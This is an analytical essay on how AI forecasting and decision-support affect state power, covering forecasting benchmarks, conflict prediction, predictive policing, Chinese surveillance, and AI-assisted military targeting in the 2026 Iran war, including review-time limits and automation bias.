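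Metaculus's tournaments allow a cleaner comparison, because a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. According to Metaculus, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the following season, a gap that chance could easily produce. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

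The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, better than the best model's 0.122, which was about the same as the general public's. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this gap had probably closed. The top system came from Cassi AI, and submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

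Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise often. It also cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", but that margin has since shrunk to almost nothing in the 2026 results.

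Another objection to ForecastBench is that half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had seen the prices too.

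Dominus also compared ForecastBench's simple models with and without access to the market price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and an uninformed guess gets 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. These models had no search tools, so the comparison is little evidence about Cassi's system, which retrieves news and combines several models. But governments often want forecasts on questions that have no market price, such as whether a particular general will defect.

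Claims that AI systems match superforecasters deserve more caution when they come from back-tests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, months before the Forecasting Research Institute did. However, a system that searches the web for news about a past question can find the answer, and even a few such leaks could inflate its score. The live tournaments avoid this problem because they ask about events that have not happened yet.

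On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems forecast about as well as a team of professionals. For a government, the larger gain may be the number of forecasts these systems can make. Ten professionals answered 99 questions in Metaculus's spring season. Software can forecast for every district in a country each morning, although nobody has shown that it would match professionals on such questions.

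### Forecasting wars

Typical tournament questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver or whether a company will file to go public. Wars are harder to forecast because they are rare. *VIEWS* describes the best-known public system for forecasting conflict, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. Every month the system forecasts deaths in conflicts that involve a government, up to 36 months ahead.

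The VIEWS team has held competitions to find out which forecasting methods work. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the first competition, most models scored worse than a forecast of no change. Even very sophisticated models failed to predict conflicts in places that had been peaceful. The no-change forecast scores well because most places stay as they are, but it can't provide early warning of a conflict.

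For the next competition, Hegre and his co-organisers asked the teams for a full range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. A single average would not distinguish a country that is certain to suffer 100 deaths from one with a 1 per cent chance of 10,000, but a relief agency should prepare for them very differently. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes models of this kind that consistently beat benchmarks built from past conflict when forecasting up to a year ahead. The improvement came from regions where fighting had already occurred, so the models were forecasting the course of known wars more than the start of new ones.

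VIEWS also tends to make conservative forecasts of escalation, as PRIO (2025) acknowledged. In its forecast for 2026, PRIO projected fewer deaths in both Ukraine and Sudan than researchers had already counted in 2025. Its projection for Sudan had more than doubled in a month as the war there worsened, but aid agencies would have needed the higher figure before the fighting intensified.

It is not clear that language models can reliably forecast conflict escalation. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two models whether deaths in 22 countries would rise at least 30 per cent above their recent level over the next 30 days. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that English-language media neglect, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from heavily covered countries, such as Israel and Iran, and so missed all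 five that occurred. Both models seemed to base their answers on a country's reputation.

A simple statistical model did better than Llama or GPT-4o, using eleven measures of recent violence and no information about which country they came from. Nemkova compared them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model catches more escalations and raises fewer false alarms. The statistical model scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33, which is also the score for always predicting escalation. The comparison was uneven, since the language models received only a country's name and a date. But when Nemkova gave them recent counts of violent events, their overall scores fell. Both language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and neither had the search tools of a system like Cassi's, so newer systems may well do better.

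*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), published in April for the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reached a similar judgement about what intelligence agencies could buy. It found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, and gave two main reasons. Weather forecasters have records of a huge number of storms, while most conflict datasets hold a few dozen or a few hundred examples. Wars also often depend on one leader's decision, which even good spies struggle to learn.

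They found that how far ahead a model can usefully forecast depends on what it is forecasting. Scores for a country's general instability can extend years ahead, while forecasts of where an event will happen rarely go beyond a few weeks. They recommend using AI to track known risk factors and to work out quickly what might follow a shock, which they suggest is possible without knowing when the shock will come.

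The successes they cite fit this pattern. Raven Sentry, an American military tool, forecast Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, where there had been many earlier attacks to learn from. Rhombus Power, an American company, says its software predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. This success is harder to interpret. The forecast would have a Brier score of 0.04, but it covers only one question. Without the company's other forecasts, including any of wars that did not happen, nobody can tell whether the result reflects skill or luck.

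### From a risk score to an intervention

To govern by forecasts, an agency needs a way to act on them. A flood agency, for example, collects data on rainfall and river levels. A model turns the data into a risk score, such as a 30 per cent chance of flooding this week. If the score passes a threshold, the agency intervenes, perhaps by moving people or sending money. Afterwards it records whether the river flooded and uses the result to improve the model.

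If acting costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it pays to act whenever the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose that moving grain out of a valley costs $1 million and saves $20 million if the flood comes. The threshold is then 5 per cent. If the agency acts on a hundred forecasts of 8 per cent, it will spend $100 million and save about $160 million, even though about 92 of the floods don't happen. But if floods forecast at 8 per cent actually happen only 3 per cent of the time, the agency will lose money, so calibration matters most near the threshold.

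Acting on forecasts has worked best in disaster warning. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households in Bangladesh after river forecasts passed a trigger that agencies had agreed in advance. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that received nothing. Those that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The payments did not require advanced AI, but better weather models can give such schemes more time. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) found that Google DeepMind's GenCast beat Europe's leading conventional forecasting system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

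This approach suits weather because storms are frequent, no one is trying to deceive the forecaster, and a false alarm usually does little harm. Forecasts about individual people have none of these advantages.

### Looking for a few dangerous people

Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning violence, and the police have a system that flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The system flags 99 plotters and 9,999 of the other 999,900 residents, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are planning violence.

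This happens because innocent people so outnumber plotters that even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than there are plotters. For half the list to be right, the system would have to flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. No public evidence suggests that any system can forecast individual violence that well. A second check may add little, because two systems that share data tend to flag the same people.

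The list's usefulness depends on what the police do with it. If they spend ten hours investigating each person, they will need about 100,000 hours, a year's work for about 60 officers, and could prevent 99 attacks. Many governments would accept that. If they detain everyone on the list, they will imprison 9,999 people who were not planning anything. The *C*/*L* rule still applies, but most of the harm from acting on the forecast now falls on the people detained, not on those who choose the threshold.

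American police have tried to forecast both who will be involved in crime and where it will happen. Chicago police drew up a list of the 426 people an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims afterwards, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police had received little guidance on what to do for the people listed, and the researchers suspect that officers used the list to find suspects.

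Forecasts of where crime will happen have a mixed record. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported that software in Los Angeles predicted up to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did, and that patrols guided by it cut crime by about 7 per cent. Some of the researchers had founded the company that sold the software. In 2023 the journalists Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu examined 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 matched a crime the police later recorded. The Plainfield police said they had hardly used the predictions.

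The consequences can be just as serious in public services. The Dutch tax authority chose childcare-benefit claims for inspection using a risk model that counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, ruining many of them. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the practice over several years, and the government resigned in January 2021.

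### Xinjiang, city brains and digital clerks

China has gone furthest in acting on forecasts about people. In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits and flags people for officers to investigate.

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the platform's mobile app. The app directed officers towards people who used too much electricity, avoided their front door or had little to do with their neighbours. At least some of its flags came from simple if-then rules, not machine learning. According to a leaked official bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the platform identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683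 of them to what the government calls education and training, and put 706 in criminal detention.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications and says that its policies in Xinjiang have prevented any terrorist attack since the end of 2016. But it imposed so many other measures at the same time, including mass internment, that nobody can credit the absence of attacks to the platform's forecasts. The platform also has no way to detect its false alarms, because a detained man commits no attack whether or not he would have committed one if free.

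City brains are systems that combine a city's cameras and databases to manage traffic, emergencies and public services. The Chinese technology company Alibaba launched the first in Hangzhou in 2016 and later credited it with moving the city from fifth to fifty-seventh in a ranking of China's most congested cities. Hangzhou also opened many new metro lines in those years, so the change in ranking does not show how much the software helped.

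Since early 2025, local governments have added language models to these systems. Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" that run on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and help with about 240 kinds of task, such as checking documents and routing residents' requests. The district reported large time savings, which outsiders have not checked. Under national guidelines issued in October 2025, agencies are to treat such models as assistants to officials. Routing complaints also gives the state a readable record of what people are unhappy about, which a forecasting system could use.

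### Protest, cameras and exports

The strongest evidence that AI helps an autocracy comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, because weather affects how likely people are to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that made protest more likely led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition. The suppliers also gained, with a firm producing about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation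 could therefore reinforce each other.

The finding has limits. The counts of unrest come from news reports, which censors may suppress most thoroughly where surveillance is heaviest. An area that buys cameras may also spend more on ordinary policing, and the two effects are hard to separate. Most importantly, facial recognition identifies people and does not forecast events. It may prevent protests simply because people expect the police to find them afterwards. In November 2022, protests against pandemic restrictions spread across several Chinese cities despite the cameras, and police then reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to trace participants.

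*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same group, counts 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese firms and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. There was no such pattern in their purchases of AI from the United States. The exports bring Chinese suppliers money and experience. Whether they also give Beijing leverage over the buyers depends on who maintains the systems and can access the data.

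### Anticipation as a form of power

In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that systems like these create a new kind of power, which is the ability to anticipate what is likely to happen and shape the outcome in advance. They add this pre-emptive power to the three kinds political scientists have long described, which are the power to win open disputes, to decide which issues come up at all, and to shape what people want.

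Forecasts have little power if they only appear in a report. They gain power when an institution connects them to thresholds, alerts, queues and automatic responses, which determine who gets attention before any official makes a visible choice. An official who later reviews a queue of cases will rarely see the ones that the software ranked near the bottom. Responsibility therefore lies partly with whoever chose the data and set the thresholds.

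Their paper offers concepts but no measurements. The novelty of this power is also debatable, since insurers and banks have acted on forecasts about individuals for generations, although AI lets institutions do so much faster and in more areas of life. The argument is persuasive as an account of power over people, because someone whom the software puts at the top of a police queue is affected whether or not the forecast is right.

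This is also why pre-emptive power over residents does not establish an advantage over other states. The Dutch tax authority had extensive power of this kind over parents and used it to accuse them of fraud they had not committed. A state cannot select a foreign government for review as it can a benefits claimant. To gain an advantage over that government, it needs accurate forecasts and an action that works even when the other side responds.

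### How acting on forecasts spoils them

Successful action can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose a model accurately gives each of ten countries an 80 per cent chance of a food crisis. If nobody acts, about eight crises will happen, and the model's Brier score, where lower is better, will be about 0.16. If aid agencies respond to every warning and halve the risk, about four will happen, and the score will be about 0.40, much worse than if the model had guessed 50 per cent each time. If the agencies then retrain the model on these results, it will assign a 40 per cent risk to the same warning signs. Agencies that act only above 50 per cent would then do nothing, and the risk would return to 80 per cent.

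Police data can err in the opposite direction. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on their records will send them back to the same places. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a well-known policing algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that residents used drugs at similar rates across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mostly to poorer neighbourhoods with more Black residents, where police had already made the most arrests.

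Acting on a forecast about a rival can also make the forecast come true, as when a state reroutes its merchant ships and the alarmed rival moves its fleet. In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that AI systems on both sides could drive such an escalation, but he gives no example of this happening.

The standard remedy is to ignore some warnings at random and compare the results with those of the warnings acted on, much as clinical trials withhold a treatment from some patients at random. A tax office can do this when it chooses whom to audit. But no government will randomly ignore warnings of an invasion, and invasions are too rare for the comparison to mean much.

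People also adapt to what the system measures. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into working air-quality monitors to improve the readings their superiors would see.

### What subordinates and citizens hide

Such deception is a special problem for autocrats. Officials who fear punishment report good news to their superiors, and citizens keep their opinions to themselves for fear of the police. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' night-time light. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so reported growth of 6 per cent would really be closer to 4.5 per cent.

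*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can leave autocrats even more misinformed, although it might seem to help them see past people who lie to them. A model learns from the state's data, and in an autocracy censorship and fear have already shaped those data. The model's output then repeats the regime's own beliefs but looks objective, so the ruler has even less reason to doubt them. Democracies have elections, courts and a free press to contradict their governments, although Farrell and his co-authors worry that AI damages these as well by adding to polarisation and distrust.

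Lu's results include a small example of this concern. Two DeepSeek models left nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan unanswered because DeepSeek's own service censored them. An official who relied on that service would have got no forecast on the subject that may matter most to China's leaders. But DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so a ministry could run a model itself and try to train the censorship out.

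Sensors offer a better answer to the problem raised in *Spirals of Delusion*, because their readings don't come from officials who fear for their careers. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when China replaced local officials' pollution readings with automatic monitoring. Reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose 35 per cent. The central government had been receiving false numbers, and the technology largely corrected them, despite tampering such as the use of gauze in Xi'an. Satellites can similarly check reports on harvests and construction, and payment records can check reports on trade.

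Forecasting works best for things that a sensor can measure. A state can use cameras to count the people in a square, but not to find out how many others would join them if they thought it was safe. Citizens have a strong reason to hide their willingness to join, and they will hide it more carefully the better they think the surveillance is. An autocrat with good AI may therefore know a great deal about the country's air and crops but still misjudge how loyal its citizens are.

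Democracies make these errors too. American and British leaders misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2003 despite having a free press. The advantage of open societies is that someone outside the government can usually find and publish the error. This happened in the Dutch case, but it took years and came too late to protect the parents.

### Whether any state has gained an advantage over others

Much of the forecasting technology is available to anyone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI superforecaster is usually a commercial frontier model inside a program that guides it through research. Small start-ups build these systems. PRIO (2026) publishes the code behind VIEWS, and *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025) found that fully open conflict models can match closed ones. A government can therefore get a good public forecast of next year's violence without owning any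 AI chips.

A state could still do better with data that nobody else has. Intercepted messages, for example, might reveal a leader's decision, which is information that public models lack. Balakrishnan and her co-authors want the United States and Britain to build such a system together, starting with years of work to clean up and standardise their intelligence agencies' data. The preparation they consider necessary suggests that even well-equipped states are far from using their secrets this way. No published test measures how much classified data would improve a forecast, and agencies that have tried it have good reason to keep the results secret.

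Nobody has yet shown that AI forecasting gives one state an advantage over another. China's purchases of facial recognition seem to have helped its government control protest at home and develop an export industry. But those gains came from identifying people and from public spending on suppliers, neither of which gives China better foresight about foreign rivals.

A state could gain an advantage in forecasting by withholding the best AI models from others. Many of the leading forecasting bots run on American models, and Washington could cut off a foreign ministry that relied on them. When Metaculus gave 65 bots identical instructions in spring 2026, the best used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.3 points against the others. A bot using an open-weight DeepSeek model came fifth with 7.2, and the margins of error overlapped. A ministry that lost its American supplier could still forecast with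 a model like DeepSeek's, though probably less accurately.

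## Decision speed: what AI shortens and what still takes time

A warning of an attack helps a government only if it can choose a response and carry it out in time. The best-known account of this process comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who divided it into four steps. Each side in a conflict observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. Soldiers call this cycle the OODA loop, after the initials of the four steps.

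Boyd claimed that the side that completes the cycle faster gains the initiative. If one army needs four hours for each cycle and its opponent needs twelve, the faster army will have moved three times by the time the slower one acts on its morning reports. The slower army then attacks positions that are already empty, and after a few rounds its commanders stop trusting their reports. Boyd thought this confusion could defeat an army before its losses did.

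John Boyd's theory of the decision cycle gives most weight to orientation, which depends on experience and on what people expect to see. An army that misreads its enemy gains little from a faster cycle, because it repeats the same mistake more often. Many later versions of the theory drop this point and treat speed as an advantage in itself. An article in Small Wars Journal takes that view furthest, predicting that in a war between militaries run by AI that can match people at most tasks, the side that slows down to let a human intervene will lose its forces. This prediction assumes that human deliberation causes the delay, but many other things also take time in present-day operations.

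### Which steps get shorter

Decision-support systems gather information and propose options, while a person formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) matches these systems to Boyd's steps. They shorten observing and orienting by sorting raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and they shorten deciding by drafting and ranking courses of action. Maven, the American military's targeting platform, did all of this in the 2026 war with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed a direction of attack and which munitions to use.

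Carrying out a decision takes as long as it did before AI. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, so it needs more than an hour to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away, however quickly someone chose it. Crews still have to fuel aircraft, and ships still have to sail into range.

The value of a faster decision depends on how long the opportunity lasts. If a missile launcher stops for 30 minutes and the nearest weapon is 15 minutes' flight away, the headquarters has 15 minutes to notice the launcher, identify it and approve a strike. If AI cuts that work from two hours to ten minutes, a strike that would certainly have missed will probably hit. Cutting it again, from ten minutes to one, adds little unless the launcher leaves early. Neither reduction matters much if the target is a building, because it won't move.

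### The bottleneck rule

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation does less for the whole than people expect. The same arithmetic applies to a headquarters. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a decision takes 10 hours of analysis and 2 hours of human review, so the analysis share *f* is 10/12. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, it takes 6 minutes, and the whole decision takes 2.1 hours instead of 12, which is 5.7 times faster. Even if the analysis were instant, the 2 hours of review would limit the gain to 6 times.

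| Analysis | Review | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours | 1 |
| 6 minutes | 2 hours | 2.1 hours | 5.7 |
| 36 seconds | 2 hours | 2.01 hours | 6.0 |
| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 10.9 |
| 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.3 hours | 40 |

Making the analysis ten times faster again (third row) saves about five minutes, while halving the review saves an hour. Once software has shortened the analysis, a commander who wants a faster decision has to reduce the time people spend checking the result.

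The rule can also be used to test published claims. CSIS cites an anonymous American official who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, which would be a fiftyfold gain in total. But if analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, as Maven's founding director recalls, then removing all of that work would let the same staff work only 33 times faster. If both the fiftyfold gain and the 97 per cent figure are right, AI must also have reduced the 3 per cent of time that analysts spent thinking.

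### What the exercises measured

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a team of 20 people did work that had required 2,000 people in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history.

This measures labour more than speed. The corps matched the older cell's performance with a hundredth of the people, but it did not necessarily make each decision a hundred times faster. An exercise is also easier than a war, because no enemy is bombing the headquarters or trying hard to deceive it. Still, needing fewer people can be an advantage in itself, because a smaller staff is easier to hide and move, and an army could use the people it frees to run more targeting cells at once.

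CSET thinks other military work could improve as much, including ammunition supply and the planning of daily air sorties, which follows a decades-old 72-hour cycle. It considers access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the necessary data exists only within individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit formats differently. More compute does not solve this problem, so a state with the world's best chips can still be slow to plan air sorties.

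In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has compared how quickly people and software plan for the same kind of problem. In the second experiment, they planned how to hit a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, making the AI about 400 times faster per plan. A general involved in the project added that not all the AI plans would work.

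The Pentagon said the software was about as accurate as people. It also mentioned a case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and said one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

Results were better in the third experiment. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. This comparison favours the software because it sets the best system against people in general, and the Air Force was assessing its own project. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Still, the software no longer seems to trade quality for speed, at least on problems this well defined.

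The software can produce more solutions than an officer has time to review. In the second experiment, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours per problem. In practice the software has to rank the solutions and the officer looks at the first few, so the ranking determines which plans the officer never sees.

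The companies had spent only two weeks developing their software for that experiment. Such fast development helps the Air Force, but it also suggests that a capable rival could build something similar. A lasting advantage is more likely to come from the data and from staffs who have learned to use the tools.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Pentagon total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

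Some accounts give the 13,000 figure as targets rather than strikes. Attackers often hit one place several times, so if 13,000 is the number of strikes, the number of separate targets was probably lower.

Sources also disagree about how much faster this was than earlier wars. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an old limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which implies an earlier rate of nearly 500 a day.

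Both can be right, because they use different baselines. CSIS gives no figure for the old limit, but it probably means the rate at which a staff could find and prepare targets in ordinary operations. It cannot mean the opening of the 2003 war, when American forces hit several times that many targets a day. For that war, planners had months to prepare their list, and more than 2,000 people worked in the targeting cell.

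The first day in Iran is more fairly compared with 2003, because many of the Iranian targets had also been in American databases for years. By that comparison, the tempo of strikes roughly doubled. The exercises suggest that the labour needed for each target fell by much more. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, because the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range.

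Accounts of what the AI did also differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that the military used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it.

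Kane and Chaudhry also cite a capacity of 5,000 targets in one day, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The campaign reached only a fifth of that on its first day.

### How long a reviewer has

There are no public figures for how long officers spent reviewing each target in Iran, but a hypothetical headquarters can show what such numbers imply. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day, they only review targets, and they review each target on the day it is struck.

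| Targets a day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5,000 | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to confirm that a target is still a radar, but it is unlikely to be enough to find out what a building is now used for. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, who said that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when there is so little time to intervene.

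A state can allow more time to review each target by assigning more people. If a thorough check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which 21 reviewers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. With eight-hour shifts, that requires a staff of 63, far fewer than the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell. Extra reviewers do not shorten any single decision, but they let a headquarters keep its tempo without rushing each one, so rushed reviews are partly a result of staffing choices. Extra reviewers cannot create more time when a target is fleeting.

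Planners can also do the checking before the operation starts. Burak Oktenli's RUSI commentary *The Hour That Worked* contrasts Epic Fury with the American bomber strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. For those strikes, planners had spent several years matching each weapon to its target, and the crews carried out decisions that others had already tested. Oktenli accepts that a few fixed sites are a much easier problem than thousands of scattered ones. He recommends only that every operation should have an identifiable point at which someone confirms that the data are still current.

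Countries that join an American-led operation traditionally hold a "red card", the right to refuse a strike that breaks their own rules. To use it, their officer needs time to review the target, the evidence and the legal case. If that time shrinks to seconds, an ally may formally keep the right but have no practical way to use it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

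The evidence of American responsibility is strong. Just Security, a law and policy journal, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to operate. Several news outlets report that a preliminary American military inquiry also found US forces likely responsible and traced the error to outdated target records at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian naval base. According to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

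AI's role is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that they thought it was a common kind of human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people, and notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But O'Connor mentions media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

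Later reports suggest that someone did have reason to doubt it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the military's targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data. The officers who approved the strike may never have seen the note.

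No public evidence settles whether Maven or Claude proposed the school, ranked it, or simply passed on an old record. A wrong database entry could have led to the same strike without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a similar error. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the real problem is a flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI.

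But AI could have contributed indirectly. Oktenli argues that Epic Fury compressed the targeting cycle and so removed the pause in which someone would have checked the data. If CNN's sources are right, people were prompted to check but overrode the prompt to save time. The bottleneck rule predicts this, because once software has shortened the other steps, verification accounts for most of the remaining delay. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error.

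AI could also have helped to prevent the strike. Software is well suited to the tedious work of comparing old and new images of thousands of sites, and the new wall was visible from space. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that the military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the official databases, so the same wrong entry could reappear in the next war.

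### Why reviewers agree with the machine

More review time helps only if people use it to form their own view. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only their instruments. When the aid recommended something the instruments plainly contradicted, most students followed the aid.

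*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and all could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

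The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to trained officers in a war. If they do, a short introductory course in AI could make an officer's judgement worse, and armies would need to train officers well beyond that level.

Reviewers can become worse at catching a system's mistakes when it is usually right. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 950 are correct. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes lets 10 through. But if approving becomes a habit after a week of mostly correct recommendations, the reviewer may catch only 20 per cent and let 40 through. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scanners' displays to keep staff alert and measure how much they miss. A targeting staff could test its reviewers in the same way.

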